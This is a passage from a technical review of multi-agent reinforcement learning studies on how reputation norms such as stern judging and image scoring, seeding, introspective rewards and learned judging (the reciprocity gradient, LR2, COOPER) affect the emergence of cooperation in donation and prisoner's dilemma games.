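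The match is only suggestive. With 10 agents, the share of seeds can change only in steps of 10 percentage points, so a true threshold of 12 percent or 21 percent would have produced the same jump. However, the paper reports that populations of other sizes needed about the same share. The seeding runs all used b/c = 5. A better test would vary the benefit, since the formula predicts about 10 percent at b/c = 10 and about 40 percent at b/c = 2.5. The formula also compares the payoffs of complete rules, which imitators do but a Q-learner that sees only its partner's label does not. And if some learners happen to discriminate early, fewer seeds should be enough. Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the effect to seeds limiting how much defection learners can get away with and making rewards less erratic.

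They acknowledge that fixing a fifth of the population may be impractical if the agents have to be physically present. Adding software bots to an online system could be cheap.

### Rewarding agents for how they would treat themselves

The other remedy changes the rewards. With an introspective reward, an agent's reward after each encounter is

R = (1 − w)U + wS,

where U is the payoff from the encounter, S is what the agent would earn against a copy of itself, and w is the weight on introspection. The copy has the same label as the agent, and the imagined encounter does not change anybody's label. With b = 5 and c = 1, S is 4 for an agent that would help a partner with its own label and 0 for an agent that would not.

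The paper writes the weight as α and uses it in two opposite senses. In its formula, α multiplies U, so α = 1 would mean no introspection, but in the description of its plots, α = 1 means maximum introspection. The paper also says that cooperation peaks at 0.8, but later calls 0.6 the optimal level. The values below follow the plots, so a higher number means more introspection.

Introspection raised cooperation to at most about 75 percent. With the weight at 1, cooperation was close to 50 percent, because the agents no longer responded to what happened in their encounters. A simple calculation shows why a moderate weight helps. If everybody has the same label and defects, an agent that switches to helping partners with that label loses c in every encounter and gains b − c against its copy. Switching therefore increases its reward if w(b − c) > (1 − w)c, which simplifies to w > c/b. At b/c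 = 5, any weight above 20 percent is enough, even if nobody else cooperates. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that the reward works like assortative matching, in which agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance. Cooperators do well in such models because they mostly benefit one another.

The condition w > c/b is the same whichever label everybody has, so introspection does not help agents agree on what the labels mean. At a weight of 0.6, nearly 90 percent of the learned rules were conditional, but the learners were sometimes divided between discriminators and reversed discriminators. Under stern judging, each group helps only its own members. If 85 percent of a population discriminates and 15 percent does the reverse, two agents picked at random belong to the same group about 75 percent of the time, so a fairly small minority with the opposite convention is enough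 to limit cooperation to the level seen in the experiment. The division also occasionally allowed unconditional defectors to return.

Anastassacos and colleagues then combined the two remedies. With 5 percent seeds and a weight of 0.6, at least 90 percent of the maximum cooperation was possible at b/c = 5. (Five percent of 10 agents is less than one agent, so this run must have had more than 10.) Without introspection, seeds must make up about a fifth of the population to make discriminating more profitable than defecting. Once introspection makes conditional cooperation attractive, the seeds only have to bias agents slightly toward one of two otherwise equally good conventions.

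### Learners that do reach cooperation

Other researchers took cooperation's failure to emerge without these remedies as a general result about reinforcement learning. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) concludes from this failure that reputation alone is not a strong factor in the emergence of cooperation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites the study for the finding that cooperation does not arise from scratch without seeds or an introspective bonus.

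Newer experiments contradict this. Chiva Gil trained 500 Q-learners under each of five imposed norms. The population converged on discrimination and cooperated under stern judging and simple standing, but collapsed into mutual defection under image scoring, shunning and always Bad. Santos and colleagues found the same division among imitators. Chiva Gil describes the results as preliminary in a three-page summary of a doctoral project, and shows them mostly as curves.

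The learning curves had a tipping point: discriminators and defectors competed at first, but once enough agents discriminated, the rest followed quickly. This took fewer discriminators under stern judging than under simple standing. The earlier calculation gave the same tipping point for both norms, but it assumed a population of only discriminators and defectors. Learners pass through many other rules on the way, and some learners help everybody for a while. Chiva Gil does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is how strongly each norm discourages helping Bad partners. If 30 percent of partners discriminate and b/c = 5, a learner that refuses to help a Bad partner saves c under either norm. Under stern judging it also gets a Good label instead of a Bad one, which is worth about another 1.5c. Learners should therefore learn to refuse Bad partners sooner under stern judging.

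Chiva Gil's agents, like those of Geng and colleagues, see both labels. According to the summary, whether the agents cooperate depends on what they observe and which learning algorithm they use. The population was also 50 times larger than in 2021, so the two studies do not show how much each change contributed. Repeating the 2021 experiment with the agent's own label added and everything else unchanged would answer much of that question.

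Geng and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents began with estimates that favoured defection. These agents could reach each of the leading eight strategies under its own norm. In a separate run with 100 agents, b/c = 5 and image scoring, the learners also became discriminators. Agents in this run were not allowed to help Bad partners, which removes the main weakness of image scoring, so the result does not necessarily conflict with Chiva Gil's result for that norm.

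The starting conditions in the run with image scoring were also less unfavourable to cooperation than its description suggests. The initial estimates favoured defection, but the agents at first acted entirely at random, because the exploration rate started at 1 and fell to 0.01 over the run. The agents in the 2021 study explored at a constant rate of 10 percent.

Geng and colleagues also let agents miss some labels under image scoring, with no help for Bad partners. An agent sees its partner's label with probability q and otherwise treats the partner as Good. Discriminators are then stable if γq > c/b, which is Nowak and Sigmund's condition with the discount factor γ added.

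### Crediting a donation to an earlier action

Learners can link an action to its effect on their own label without seeing that label. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied 50 Q-learners that observe the partner's label and whether the partner belongs to their own group. Only one agent in each encounter decides whether to donate. When an agent receives a donation or is refused one, it updates its estimate for the last action it took as a donor. That action determined its current label, so any reward for a Good label is credited to the action that produced it. Over many encounters, an agent learns to prefer cooperating if the extra donations that follow are worth more than c, which is roughly the comparison behind the tipping point.

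| Study | What agents observe | How an action is connected with its effect on the label | Outcome under imposed stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Partner's label | No direct connection | About 40 percent cooperation at b/c = 10, negligible at 5 |
| Smit and Santos | Partner's label and group | Donations count towards the previous action | High cooperation at b/c = 10, less reliable at lower ratios |
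| Chiva Gil | Both labels | The agent's own label is part of the next situation | Cooperation |
| Geng and colleagues | Both labels | The agent's own label is part of the next situation | Cooperation can emerge from estimates that favour defection |

The pattern fits the explanation above for the 2021 failure, but the studies differ in too many other ways for it to prove that explanation. Chiva Gil counts the 2024 study and the one by Anastassacos and colleagues among the studies in which reputation systems were less effective than they can be.

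Smit and Santos were mainly interested in fairness between groups. In their model, 90 percent of agents belong to a majority group and 10 percent to a minority. One four-bit norm applies to encounters within a group and another to encounters between groups, giving 256 combined norms. Agents can also treat insiders and outsiders differently. Smit and Santos first tested all 65,536 combinations of a combined norm and one strategy for each group for stability in a very large population. They measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

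In a stable combination, the majority can cooperate while the minority always defects, but not the reverse, because of the groups' sizes. If only minority agents act on labels, an agent with a Good label has a 10 percent chance that its next potential donor will reward it. With b = 5, the label brings in 0.5 on average, which is less than the donation of 1 needed to earn it. If only majority agents act on labels, the same donation brings in 4.5 on average.

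Cooperation and fairness could both be high if each of the two norms was either stern judging or simple standing, even if the two norms differed. The norm used within groups had the most effect on overall cooperation. If it was stern judging or simple standing, cooperation fell little even when shunning or image scoring governed encounters between groups. Since image scoring depends only on the action, using it between groups could work where agents know little about the reputations of outsiders.

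An outcome can be stable without learners reaching it. Smit and Santos trained 45 majority agents and 5 minority agents under the norms that had looked best in the analysis, with 50 runs per norm and 250,000 interactions per run. Even at a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 10, several of these norms lost cooperation, fairness or both. Stern judging and its close variants lost very little. Combining stern judging within groups with simple standing between them was less reliable, and runs ended in three different patterns about equally often. Smit and Santos suggest that learning departs from the analysis partly because agents revise their estimates after every interaction, before labels have settled.

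### How agents update their estimates

Chiva Gil compared four versions of the learning algorithm under stern judging, at b/c ratios from 2 to 8. Two versions update after every encounter, and two update after a batch of encounters. Both "frequency-adjusted" updates and stochastic updates made cooperation easier to reach.

Frequency-adjusted updates change an estimate more if the agent has used that action more often. Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.01 meets 40 Good partners in one batch, defects against 38 of them and cooperates with 2. If it averages the results for each action and makes one correction per action, both estimates move 1 percent of the way towards those averages. If it instead corrects its estimates one encounter at a time, its estimate for defecting moves about 32 percent of the way, and its estimate for cooperating only 2 percent.

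Working through the encounters one at a time helps a population get out of defection. When everybody defects, rewards are poor, and each agent's estimate for defecting falls quickly. Its estimate for cooperating is slow to change and may still be fairly high. Agents therefore go back to cooperating from time to time, and if enough of them start to discriminate at once, the population passes the tipping point. With averaged updates, both estimates fall at nearly the same speed, and this second chance largely disappears. (The name can be confusing. In a 2010 paper by Kaisers and Tuyls, which Chiva Gil cites, frequency adjustment means the opposite correction, which makes rarely used actions learn as fast as common ones.)

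Geng and colleagues found that uneven updating can produce cooperation without labels. Two Q-learners play the donation game with no information about each other, and both start with the same pair of estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Defecting always yields c more than cooperating, yet the agents can stay near the point where these estimates are equal and cooperate most of the time. This requires optimistic enough initial estimates and an exploration rate below 1 − √(c/b), which is 55 percent at b/c = 5. When cooperating looks better, both agents cooperate and do well, and the estimate for defecting changes slowly because they rarely defect. When defecting looks better, both defect, and its estimate soon drops.

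Geng and colleagues do not count this as real cooperation, because it depends on too little exploration and biased estimates. Since some of the cooperation in an experiment with labels may have nothing to do with the labels, it is useful to compare any norm with one that carries no information, as Anastassacos and colleagues did with the always Bad norm.

Stochastic updates help in a different way. When an agent bases an estimate on only a few encounters, a lucky run of partners can lead it to try something new. Averaging over many encounters removes most of that luck. Geng and colleagues showed that these random fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the number of encounters in a batch, so cutting the batch from 64 to 4 makes them four times as large.

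The effect on the outcome can be much larger than that. Geng and colleagues calculated how often a Q-learner that plays against itself moves between the two equilibria of a one-shot stag hunt. For the payoffs of their stag hunt, given earlier, the two rates are roughly proportional to

e^(−B/(16β)) for leaving defection and e^(−4B/β) for leaving cooperation,

where β is the learning rate and e is the mathematical constant. Both moves become exponentially rarer as batches grow. The exponent for leaving cooperation is 64 times as large, so with small batches learners can escape from defection fairly soon and then hardly ever return. With large batches they stay wherever they started for a very long time.

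When exploration is rare, learners cooperate most of the time if cooperation is risk-dominant, as it easily is in the stag hunt that stern judging creates at b/c = 5. However, this result was calculated for a single game without reputations, and nobody has yet derived the corresponding rates for a population with labels. The result is consistent with Chiva Gil's finding about stochastic updates, and it gives one reason why 10,000 episodes with large batches might not be long enough for a population to leave defection.

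Among imitators, the random fluctuations that help small populations escape bad equilibria are proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. Among Q-learners, larger batches similarly reduce fluctuations, so a population of 500 can still fluctuate enough to escape if each agent learns from few encounters at a time.

### Identical learners, different outcomes

Smit and Santos gave some of their agents initial estimates that matched the group-blind discriminator and varied how many agents got them. Under stern judging, the outcome depended more on these estimates when the ratio b/c was lower, making cooperation less profitable. The prepared agents gave others a reason to care about their labels, as seeds do, but unlike seeds they could stop discriminating if it was unprofitable.

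In other cases, random differences at the start are enough to make populations with the same rules and settings diverge. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. A player that defects on a cooperator gets 1 + t, and the cooperator gets −t, so t measures the temptation to defect. Initial actions, estimates and reputations were random.

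Reputation here is a number between 0 and 1 that rises when an agent cooperates and falls when it defects. It determines how much an agent's reward depends on its neighbours' payoffs, rather than whom the agent helps, as in the donation game with labels. An agent learns mainly from its own payoff when its neighbours have low reputations, and mainly from theirs when they have high reputations. This use of reputation is closer to an introspective reward than to a norm, because it changes what counts as success for the agent.

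The population cooperated fully if t was 0.42 or less and defected at much higher values. Around t = 0.45 to 0.47, the outcome varied between runs. At t = 0.47, some runs ended with almost no cooperation and others with about 80 percent. Defectors spread at first in both kinds of run. If a few clusters of cooperators survived and grew large enough, they took over most of the grid. Otherwise, cooperation died out.

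Zhao and colleagues estimate that cooperating is worthwhile for an agent if its neighbours' average reputation exceeds 4t/(1 + 5t). If steady cooperators have a reputation of 1 and steady defectors 0, an agent needs two cooperating neighbours at t = 0.3 and three at t = 0.47. Random starting positions often put two cooperators next to the same agent but less often three, so the outcome depends more on chance at the higher value of t.

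In runs where cooperation prevailed, agents had learned to cooperate whenever at least two agents in their neighbourhood, counting themselves, were cooperating. In the other runs, agents preferred defection in every situation. These agents had hardly ever experienced a cooperative neighbourhood, so their estimates for such situations stayed close to their random starting values.

Cooperation required a high discount factor, consistent with Geng and colleagues' condition, and a low learning rate. The need for a low learning rate is harder to reconcile with the idea that random fluctuations help, because a higher rate makes estimates fluctuate more. On the grid, fast learners forgot earlier rewards and settled for short-term gains before reputations could build up. Such fluctuations can destroy new clusters of cooperators as well as create them, so whether they help probably depends on how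 many agents have to change their behaviour together.

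## Learning to judge without an imposed norm: the 2021 experiment and its explanation

In the second half of their 2021 study, Anastassacos and colleagues removed the central judge. After each encounter, a random third agent labeled both players. Agents learned which label to give in each of the four cases, rather than picking one of the sixteen norms from a list. They learned this while learning whom to help, with the same learning and exploration rates as before.

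An agent earns no reward for judging others, so it can learn whether its judgments are good only from what it later earns in its own encounters, which depends mostly on how others judge it. When agents learn by imitating each other, this lack of reward lets norms change by neutral drift, which is why Xu and colleagues thought reputation would need additional mechanisms. The 2021 experiment tested two such mechanisms, seeds and introspective rewards, on agents that learn from their own experience.

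### How much help the learners needed

Without help, the agents quickly learned to defect against everybody. When everyone defects, labels carry no information because all agents behave alike. Nobody acts on the labels either, so a judge's rewards don't change when its verdicts do, and the judge has nothing to learn from.

Each remedy helped less than it had under an imposed norm. The benefit-to-cost ratio is 5 throughout.

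| Help given | Imposed stern judging | Agents judge one another |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost no cooperation | Defection |
| Seeds only | Reliable cooperation from 20 percent seeds | About 30 percent cooperation among learners with 50 percent seeds |
| Introspective reward only | Up to about 75 percent | Better than seeds alone, but inconsistent |
| Both, with an introspection weight of 0.6 | At least 90 percent with 5 percent seeds | About 80 percent with 50 percent seeds |

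The tipping-point calculation suggests why seeding takes so many more agents here. Under an imposed norm, seeds only have to reward Good labels. Without one, they also have to supply the verdicts that make a Good label worth having. Suppose seeds make up a share k of the population and judge by one of the four norms that keep out defectors, while the learners' verdicts are uninformative. A learner that discriminates then gains a better label only when a seed judges it, and gains from that label only when it next meets a seed. Discriminating beats defecting if

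b · k² · (1 − 2e) > c,

where e is the rate of wrong labels. With b/c = 5, k must be above about 45 percent, compared with 20 percent under an imposed norm. In a population of 10, four seeds make up 44 percent of a learner's possible partners and judges, which is just too few, and five make up 56 percent. Even with five, the advantage of discriminating is less than a third of what it would be under an imposed norm, so it is not surprising that seeding half the population produced so little cooperation.

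This calculation assumes that the seeds judge well. The paper specifies their action rule but not their norm, and the formula would not apply if the seeds, like everybody else, had to learn how to judge. Varying the benefit could test the formula, which predicts a threshold of about 32 percent at b/c = 10.

Introspective rewards may have worked better than seeds because they do not depend on anyone's verdicts, but they give agents no reason to judge accurately. Anastassacos and colleagues report that the learned strategies were uncoordinated and that noise in the introspective reward dominated them as the weight approached 1.

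### Why image scoring won

With both remedies in place, the agents coordinated on image scoring about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent expected from a judge that chose its four labels at random. The agents also became discriminators. Stern judging, the most successful norm in most studies with public labels, was not the most common outcome.

Anastassacos and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of image scoring, where an agent's label depends only on what it did, whatever its partner's reputation. They argue that these labels give learners enough information to guide them towards cooperation.

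Their explanation is most convincing for the start of learning, when untrained judges assign labels almost at random. The table shows how often one competent judge would label each type of agent Good if half of all partners had been labeled Good at random.

| Judge's norm | Unconditional cooperator | Discriminator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Simple standing | 100% | 100% | 50% |
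| Stern judging | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Shunning | 50% | 50% | 0% |

When the existing labels are meaningless, image scoring still separates cooperators from defectors completely, but stern judging does not separate them at all. Stern judging picks out discriminators, but few learners discriminate at this stage. A norm that uses the partner's label works best once labels are informative, and in this experiment the agents have to make the labels informative themselves.

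The paper's further claim that image scoring and discrimination form a stable equilibrium is harder to accept. Unconditional cooperators can invade under image scoring, and the population then drifts towards universal defection, as *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* also finds. Chiva Gil's Q-learners collapsed into defection under image scoring too. Geng and colleagues' Q-learners became discriminators, but in a run that did not allow them to help Bad partners.

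The seeds in the 2021 experiment prevent the last step of this collapse. Half the population consists of fixed discriminators, so the share of discriminators never falls to the tipping point of about 20 percent. Unconditional cooperators could still spread among the learners, but this would not allow defectors to take over.

Seeds do not explain why the learners refused Bad partners. Under image scoring, helping a Bad partner lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and earns it a Good label, which is worth at least 2.5 when half or more of the population discriminates. But a learner that observes only its partner's label, as in the first half of the study, mostly learns about the loss. Introspective rewards also favour helping partners who share the learner's own label, which is usually Good if cooperation is common. Together, these effects would produce discriminators. If this is right, image scoring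 survived partly because the learners could not detect the advantage of helping everybody. Learners that also observe their own label might detect it, which would fit Chiva Gil's result.

Exploration raises another difficulty because it keeps producing undeserved Bad labels. Under image scoring, these labels eventually lead discriminators to refuse about half of their partners, yet the paper reports about 80 percent cooperation.

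Some of the judges may have been more lenient towards agents that refused Bad partners. Let s be the share of verdicts that follow stern judging, with the rest following image scoring, and let p be the chance that exploration or error reverses a label. If everybody discriminates, the share of Good agents settles at

h = g / (g + p), where g = p + s(1 − 2p).

If the learners explore at the same rate when they judge, and the seeds never explore, p is about 5 percent in a population that is half seeds.

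| Verdicts that follow stern judging | Share of agents labelled Good |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 50% | 91% |
| All | 95% |

A quarter of the verdicts would be enough to produce roughly the level of cooperation seen in the experiment. A similar share of unconditional cooperators would also be enough, because they become Good again by helping Bad partners.

How the seeds judged therefore matters. If they used stern judging, half of all verdicts came from that norm, and the learners' image scoring worked only as part of a mixture. If the seeds used image scoring and the 75 percent includes them, only about half of the learners need to have chosen it. Running the experiment with different norms for the seeds would distinguish these possibilities. Letting the seeds start to learn once cooperation was established would also do so, since a stable equilibrium should survive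 without them.

### Following one verdict

A single case illustrates the difficulty of learning to judge. Suppose that everybody discriminates, all judges use image scoring, b = 5 and c = 1. Finn has just refused to help a Good partner, and Eva is the judge.

1. Eva correctly marks Finn Bad.
2. Gus meets Finn next and refuses to help. Finn loses 5 and Gus saves 1.
3. Another judge marks Gus Bad for refusing.
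4. Eva meets Gus and refuses to help, which saves her 1. A judge then marks her Bad, and her next partner refuses to help her, which loses her 5.

Eva ends up 4 worse off than if she had wrongly marked Finn Good. In that case Gus would have helped Finn and kept his Good label, Eva would have helped Gus, and her next partner would have helped her.

The result depends on how other agents judge. Under stern judging, Gus earns a Good label by refusing Finn if Finn is Bad and by helping him if he is Good, so Eva's verdict on Finn has no effect on Gus's label. She gains only if she is Finn's next partner, when marking him Bad lets her refuse him and save 1. In a population of 10 this happens one time in nine, so the verdict is worth about 0.11 to her on average, while the rewards from a single encounter range from −1 to 5. In a population of 500 it would be worth about 0.002.

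Q-learning is badly suited to finding such effects, because a verdict changes somebody else's label, and Eva's next situation reflects that change only if she meets Finn straight away. Showing agents their own labels does not solve this problem. Smit and Santos used a simple rule to credit donations to earlier actions, but there is no equally simple rule for verdicts, because a verdict's effects can reach the judge through any number of other agents.

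Lin and colleagues call this the influence attribution problem in *The Reciprocity Gradient*. Every action or verdict changes someone's reputation, which changes how others act and how still others judge them, and some of these effects eventually return to the agent that caused them. To choose well, the agent has to add up the effects from all these paths. The combined effect appears as noise in sampled rewards, and Lin and colleagues find that learners relying on those rewards often settle on the same response in every situation.

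Even if Eva attributed every reward correctly, she would not necessarily judge accurately. In the example with image scoring, she does best by marking Finn Good, and under stern judging she does slightly better by marking him Bad. Both are true whether or not he deserves the mark. Accurate verdicts are useful mainly because other agents learn from them that they will lose help if they defect. This learning takes many encounters, and the whole population shares the benefit.

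### Calculating the effects through models of other agents

Lin and colleagues address the attribution problem by calculating the effects of a verdict instead of waiting for them to show up in rewards. Their game replaces the two labels with ratings from 0 to 1, and a donor can give any fraction of the full donation. The recipient then gives the donor a rating that future partners can see. The learner has one neural network for deciding how much to give and another for rating donors.

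A gradient shows how much the total reward would change if each of a network's parameters changed slightly. The learner obtains it in three stages.

1. It plays against the other agents and records their public actions and ratings.
2. It trains a model of each agent to predict how much that agent gives and how it rates others.
3. It replays the same sequence of meetings with the models in place of the real agents, and calculates how small changes in its own networks would affect its total reward.

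It then adjusts its networks in the direction that raises the reward, and repeats the process. The calculation works because the models are smooth functions, so the effects along a path can be multiplied together. Suppose raising Finn's rating by 0.1 makes Gus give him 0.08 more, this raises Gus's rating by 0.04, and Eva then gives Gus 0.02 more. Along this path, Eva's reward falls by 0.02 times c. The reciprocity gradient adds up the effects along all such paths without listing them. In a check with three agents and three encounters, the calculated gradient for one parameter was 0.0100. Changing that parameter slightly and replaying the game gave an estimate of 0.0101.

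In the main test, one learner faced two fixed agents, with b = 10 and c = 1. One agent never gave anything. The other, a conditional cooperator, gave almost everything if its own rating and its partner's were both 1, half if only one was, and almost nothing if both were 0. The learner therefore had to earn a good rating and raise the cooperator's rating by praising it.

The learner earned 99 percent of the full-cooperation reference, the payoff it would get if it and the cooperator always helped each other and it gave the defector nothing. In all 20 runs it learned to give more to partners with high ratings and to rate generous donors higher. Three standard methods that learn from sampled rewards earned 69 to 80 percent, and in 10 runs each they never learned to vary their giving or their ratings. The paper describes their constant behaviour as giving almost nothing in one passage and almost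 everything in another. An agent that always helped both partners could earn up to 89 percent of the reference, so the evidence that the method had solved a harder problem comes more from the learned policies than from the payoffs.

The learner judged successfully only when agents met repeatedly. When each agent could donate to each other agent only once per episode, which is closer to how strangers interact, the payoff fell to about 80 percent. The learner still discriminated when giving in six of seven runs, but its ratings became constant in all seven. Even with repeated meetings, the gradient for judging was only about 4 percent of the gradient for giving, and the researchers had compensated with a learning rate 100 times higher. With single meetings it was about 0.3 percent, and the higher learning rate was no longer enough.

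The learner's ratings also depended on its partners. The conditional cooperator responds to praise, which gives the learner a direct stake in the ratings it assigns. When the learner faced agents that followed simple standing or stern judging, and learned to give and rate at the same time, its ratings became constant even with repeated meetings. It still earned 93 percent of the reference with simple standing and 73 percent with stern judging. This is what one would expect if accurate judging brings little gain among ordinary discriminators. The evidence is less clear for separate runs that trained only the ratings, with direct access to the other agents' rules. According to one passage, the ratings closely followed the donor's action, which amounts to image scoring, but a summary table lists them as constant.

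The best response isn't always to cooperate, either. In a version with a prisoner's dilemma, the payoff per round was 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting on a cooperator. Against two stern judges, the learner earned 3.62 per round by occasionally defecting on partners in good standing before its own rating fell.

The method finds a good response to an established population, whatever norm that population uses. It does not select among norms, because the other agents never change how they act or judge. For example, it cannot move a population from shunning to stern judging or start a reputation system among defectors. In the 2021 experiment, however, all the unseeded agents were learning at once. A model of such an agent may be out of date soon after the learner trains it, and Lin and colleagues do not study that case.

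## Algorithms of 2025 and 2026 that learn or choose the norm

Three other designs address populations in which every agent keeps adapting, a case that the reciprocity gradient leaves open. LR2 changes the agents' rewards so that a good reputation is valuable in itself. COOPER keeps the rewards unchanged and trains each agent's opinions together with its actions. In the third design, one learner outside the game sets the norm for all the agents.

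### LR2: reputation as part of the reward

Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a square grid. Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and must take the same action towards all of them. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. In the runs discussed here, S is −0.33 unless stated otherwise, and T, the temptation to defect, ranges from 1.30 to 1.37.

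Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward or LR2, gives each agent two neural networks. One decides whether to cooperate, based on the reputations of the agent and its neighbours. The other judges the neighbours, based on their latest actions and their reputations. An agent's reputation P is a running average of its neighbours' judgements and lies between 0 and 1. The acting network learns from the reward

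r = βG + (1 − β)PG,

where G is the agent's payoff from the game and β is a weight. With β = 0.6, an agent that earns 4 counts it as 4 if its reputation is 1, but only as 2.4 if its reputation is 0.

The judging network learns in a separate step. Agents first play, judge one another and update their acting networks. They then play again, and each agent sees how its neighbours treat it after the update. It adjusts its judgements in the direction that would have made those neighbours more useful to it. Neighbours on a grid never change, so each agent plays again with the same agents it judged and can learn from the effects of its judgements more easily than it could among strangers.

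The judge decides which neighbours are useful by comparing what it earned from each with its average over all of them. The printed formula sums these differences, which always gives zero, so the program presumably uses each difference separately. A second term penalises the judge for disagreeing with the other neighbours of the agent it is judging.

By the end of training, defectors had reputations below 0.1 and cooperators had about 0.75 or more. These figures allow a rough prediction of when cooperation should last. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 3 − 0.33 = 2.67, while a defector in its place would earn 3T. If reputations are 0.75 and 0, cooperating brings the higher reward when

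2.67 × [β + 0.75(1 − β)] > 3Tβ.

| β | Highest T at which cooperating is better | Cooperation at T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 1.34 | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 15% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The prediction fits the results well. Cooperation survived at all four values of T with β = 0.5 and failed at all four with β = 0.7. With β = 0.6, the predicted limit lies in the middle of the range, where cooperation fell from 82 to 15 percent. Reward scaling therefore seems to account for most of what LR2 achieves, as long as judges can tell cooperators from defectors.

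### Does LR2 depend on clustering?

Ren and colleagues also credit the clustering of cooperators. At T = 1.33, defectors spread at first because untrained judges did not lower defectors' reputations. A few clusters of cooperators survived and expanded once the judges did so consistently. This fits the calculation above. An agent inside a cluster has four cooperating neighbours and an agent on a straight edge has three, but an agent with only two would do better by defecting at β = 0.6.

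The appendix, however, shows that LR2 can work without clusters. The researchers also tried other grids and populations whose agents met random partners each round.

| Partners per round | Arrangement | Cooperation at T = 1.30 | Cooperation at T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fixed neighbours | 97% | 65% |
| 4 | Fixed neighbours | 82% | 15% |
| 8 | Fixed neighbours | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | Random | 99% | 99% |
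| 4 | Random | 99% | 98% |
| 8 | Random | 0% | 0% |

Cooperation was higher with random partners than with fixed neighbours, and it collapsed in both arrangements when agents had eight partners. One likely reason for the collapse is that an agent takes the same action towards everyone it meets in a round. An agent with one partner can refuse to help a defector without harming anybody else, but an agent with eight would also be refusing any cooperators in the group. This does not explain why random groups of four did so much better than fixed ones.

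The result for random pairs is odd for another reason. Agents cooperated 99 percent of the time, even though the printed formulas give a judge in a pair nothing to learn from. A judge with one partner has no average to compare that partner with and no other neighbour to disagree with, so both terms are zero. Either the program departs from the formulas or cooperation in pairs does not require agents to learn how to judge.

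### What norm LR2 learns

Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with four fixed norms on the four-neighbour grid.

| How agents judge | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2 | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Shunning | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They conclude that LR2 consistently outperforms the fixed norms, but simple standing did better at the two highest temptations. LR2's results nearly match those of image scoring, and its judges gave high marks to cooperators and very low ones to defectors. The agents had probably learned something close to image scoring, the norm that also emerged most often in the 2021 experiment.

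Stern judging, usually the strongest norm with shared labels, produced no cooperation. Under this norm, an agent earns a Good label by defecting against a Bad one, so an agent surrounded mostly by defectors can defect against everyone and still keep much of its reputation. It then collects nearly the full reward from exploiting any cooperator nearby.

### Objections to scaling the reward

In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), who developed COOPER, criticise LR2's reward. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets a negative payoff, and the reward gives that loss more weight if the agent has a good reputation. At β = 0.6, a loss of 0.33 counts in full for an agent with a reputation of 1 but as 0.20 for one with a reputation of 0. The reward therefore discourages agents with the best reputations most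 strongly from cooperating when the other agent defects.

The objection is correct for an isolated cooperator, but scaling also enlarges gains. On the grid, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour roughly breaks even, earning 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. With two or more, its total is positive, and a better reputation raises its reward. LR2's runs begin with about half the agents cooperating, so only about one cooperator in sixteen starts with no cooperating neighbours.

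Song and colleagues tested LR2 with reputations from −1 to 1 and β = 0.5. With these settings, an agent with a reputation of −1 counts every payoff as zero, so it learns nothing from the game. LR2 did worse than COOPER in that test, perhaps partly because of this change of scale.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under LR2, which is a more basic limit. Defectors earn 0 from one another, which scaling cannot change, and a lone cooperator still makes a loss. Unlike the introspective reward of the 2021 study, LR2's reward cannot make cooperation worthwhile when nobody else cooperates. The method also depends on where the payoff scale has its zero, so adding the same amount to every payoff would alter what LR2 agents learn even though it would leave the game unchanged.

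LR2 also works only if almost all agents use it. When 10 percent of the agents learned from game payoffs alone, cooperation fell from 82 to 35 percent at T = 1.30 and disappeared at T = 1.35. When 30 percent did, cooperation disappeared at every value of T tested. These agents count their payoffs in full, so they have much less reason to protect their reputations.

Reputation can support cooperation purely as information when the temptation to defect is small. In another test, agents could see reputations, but their rewards were not scaled by reputation. They cooperated 95 percent of the time when T was 1.1 and S was −0.1, and not at all when T was 1.3 and S was −0.3. LR2 reached 100 and 98 percent in the same two games. Agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions did not cooperate in either.

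### COOPER: opinions that serve their holder

COOPER, short for Cooperation with Emergent Reputation, gives each agent a private opinion of every other agent, expressed as a number between −1 and 1. Agents share their opinions with their neighbours on a fixed network but play with random partners from the whole population. Each round has three steps.

1. A gossip module combines the agent's opinions with those of its neighbours.
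2. An acting module uses the combined opinions to decide whether to cooperate with the current partner.
3. A judging module revises the agent's opinion of that partner, using the last two encounters between the pair.

All three modules are neural networks that learn from the agent's own game rewards. In training, the acting module receives the revised opinion from the third step, so one reward signal can adjust all three modules. A judgement counts as good if it helps the judge choose a profitable action. This gives agents a direct reason to judge well, which they lacked when all verdicts went into one public label.

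A drawback of this arrangement is that the acting module trains on a different kind of input from the one it uses during play. The revised opinion used in training already reflects the action that the reward is supposed to evaluate, while the opinion available during play does not.

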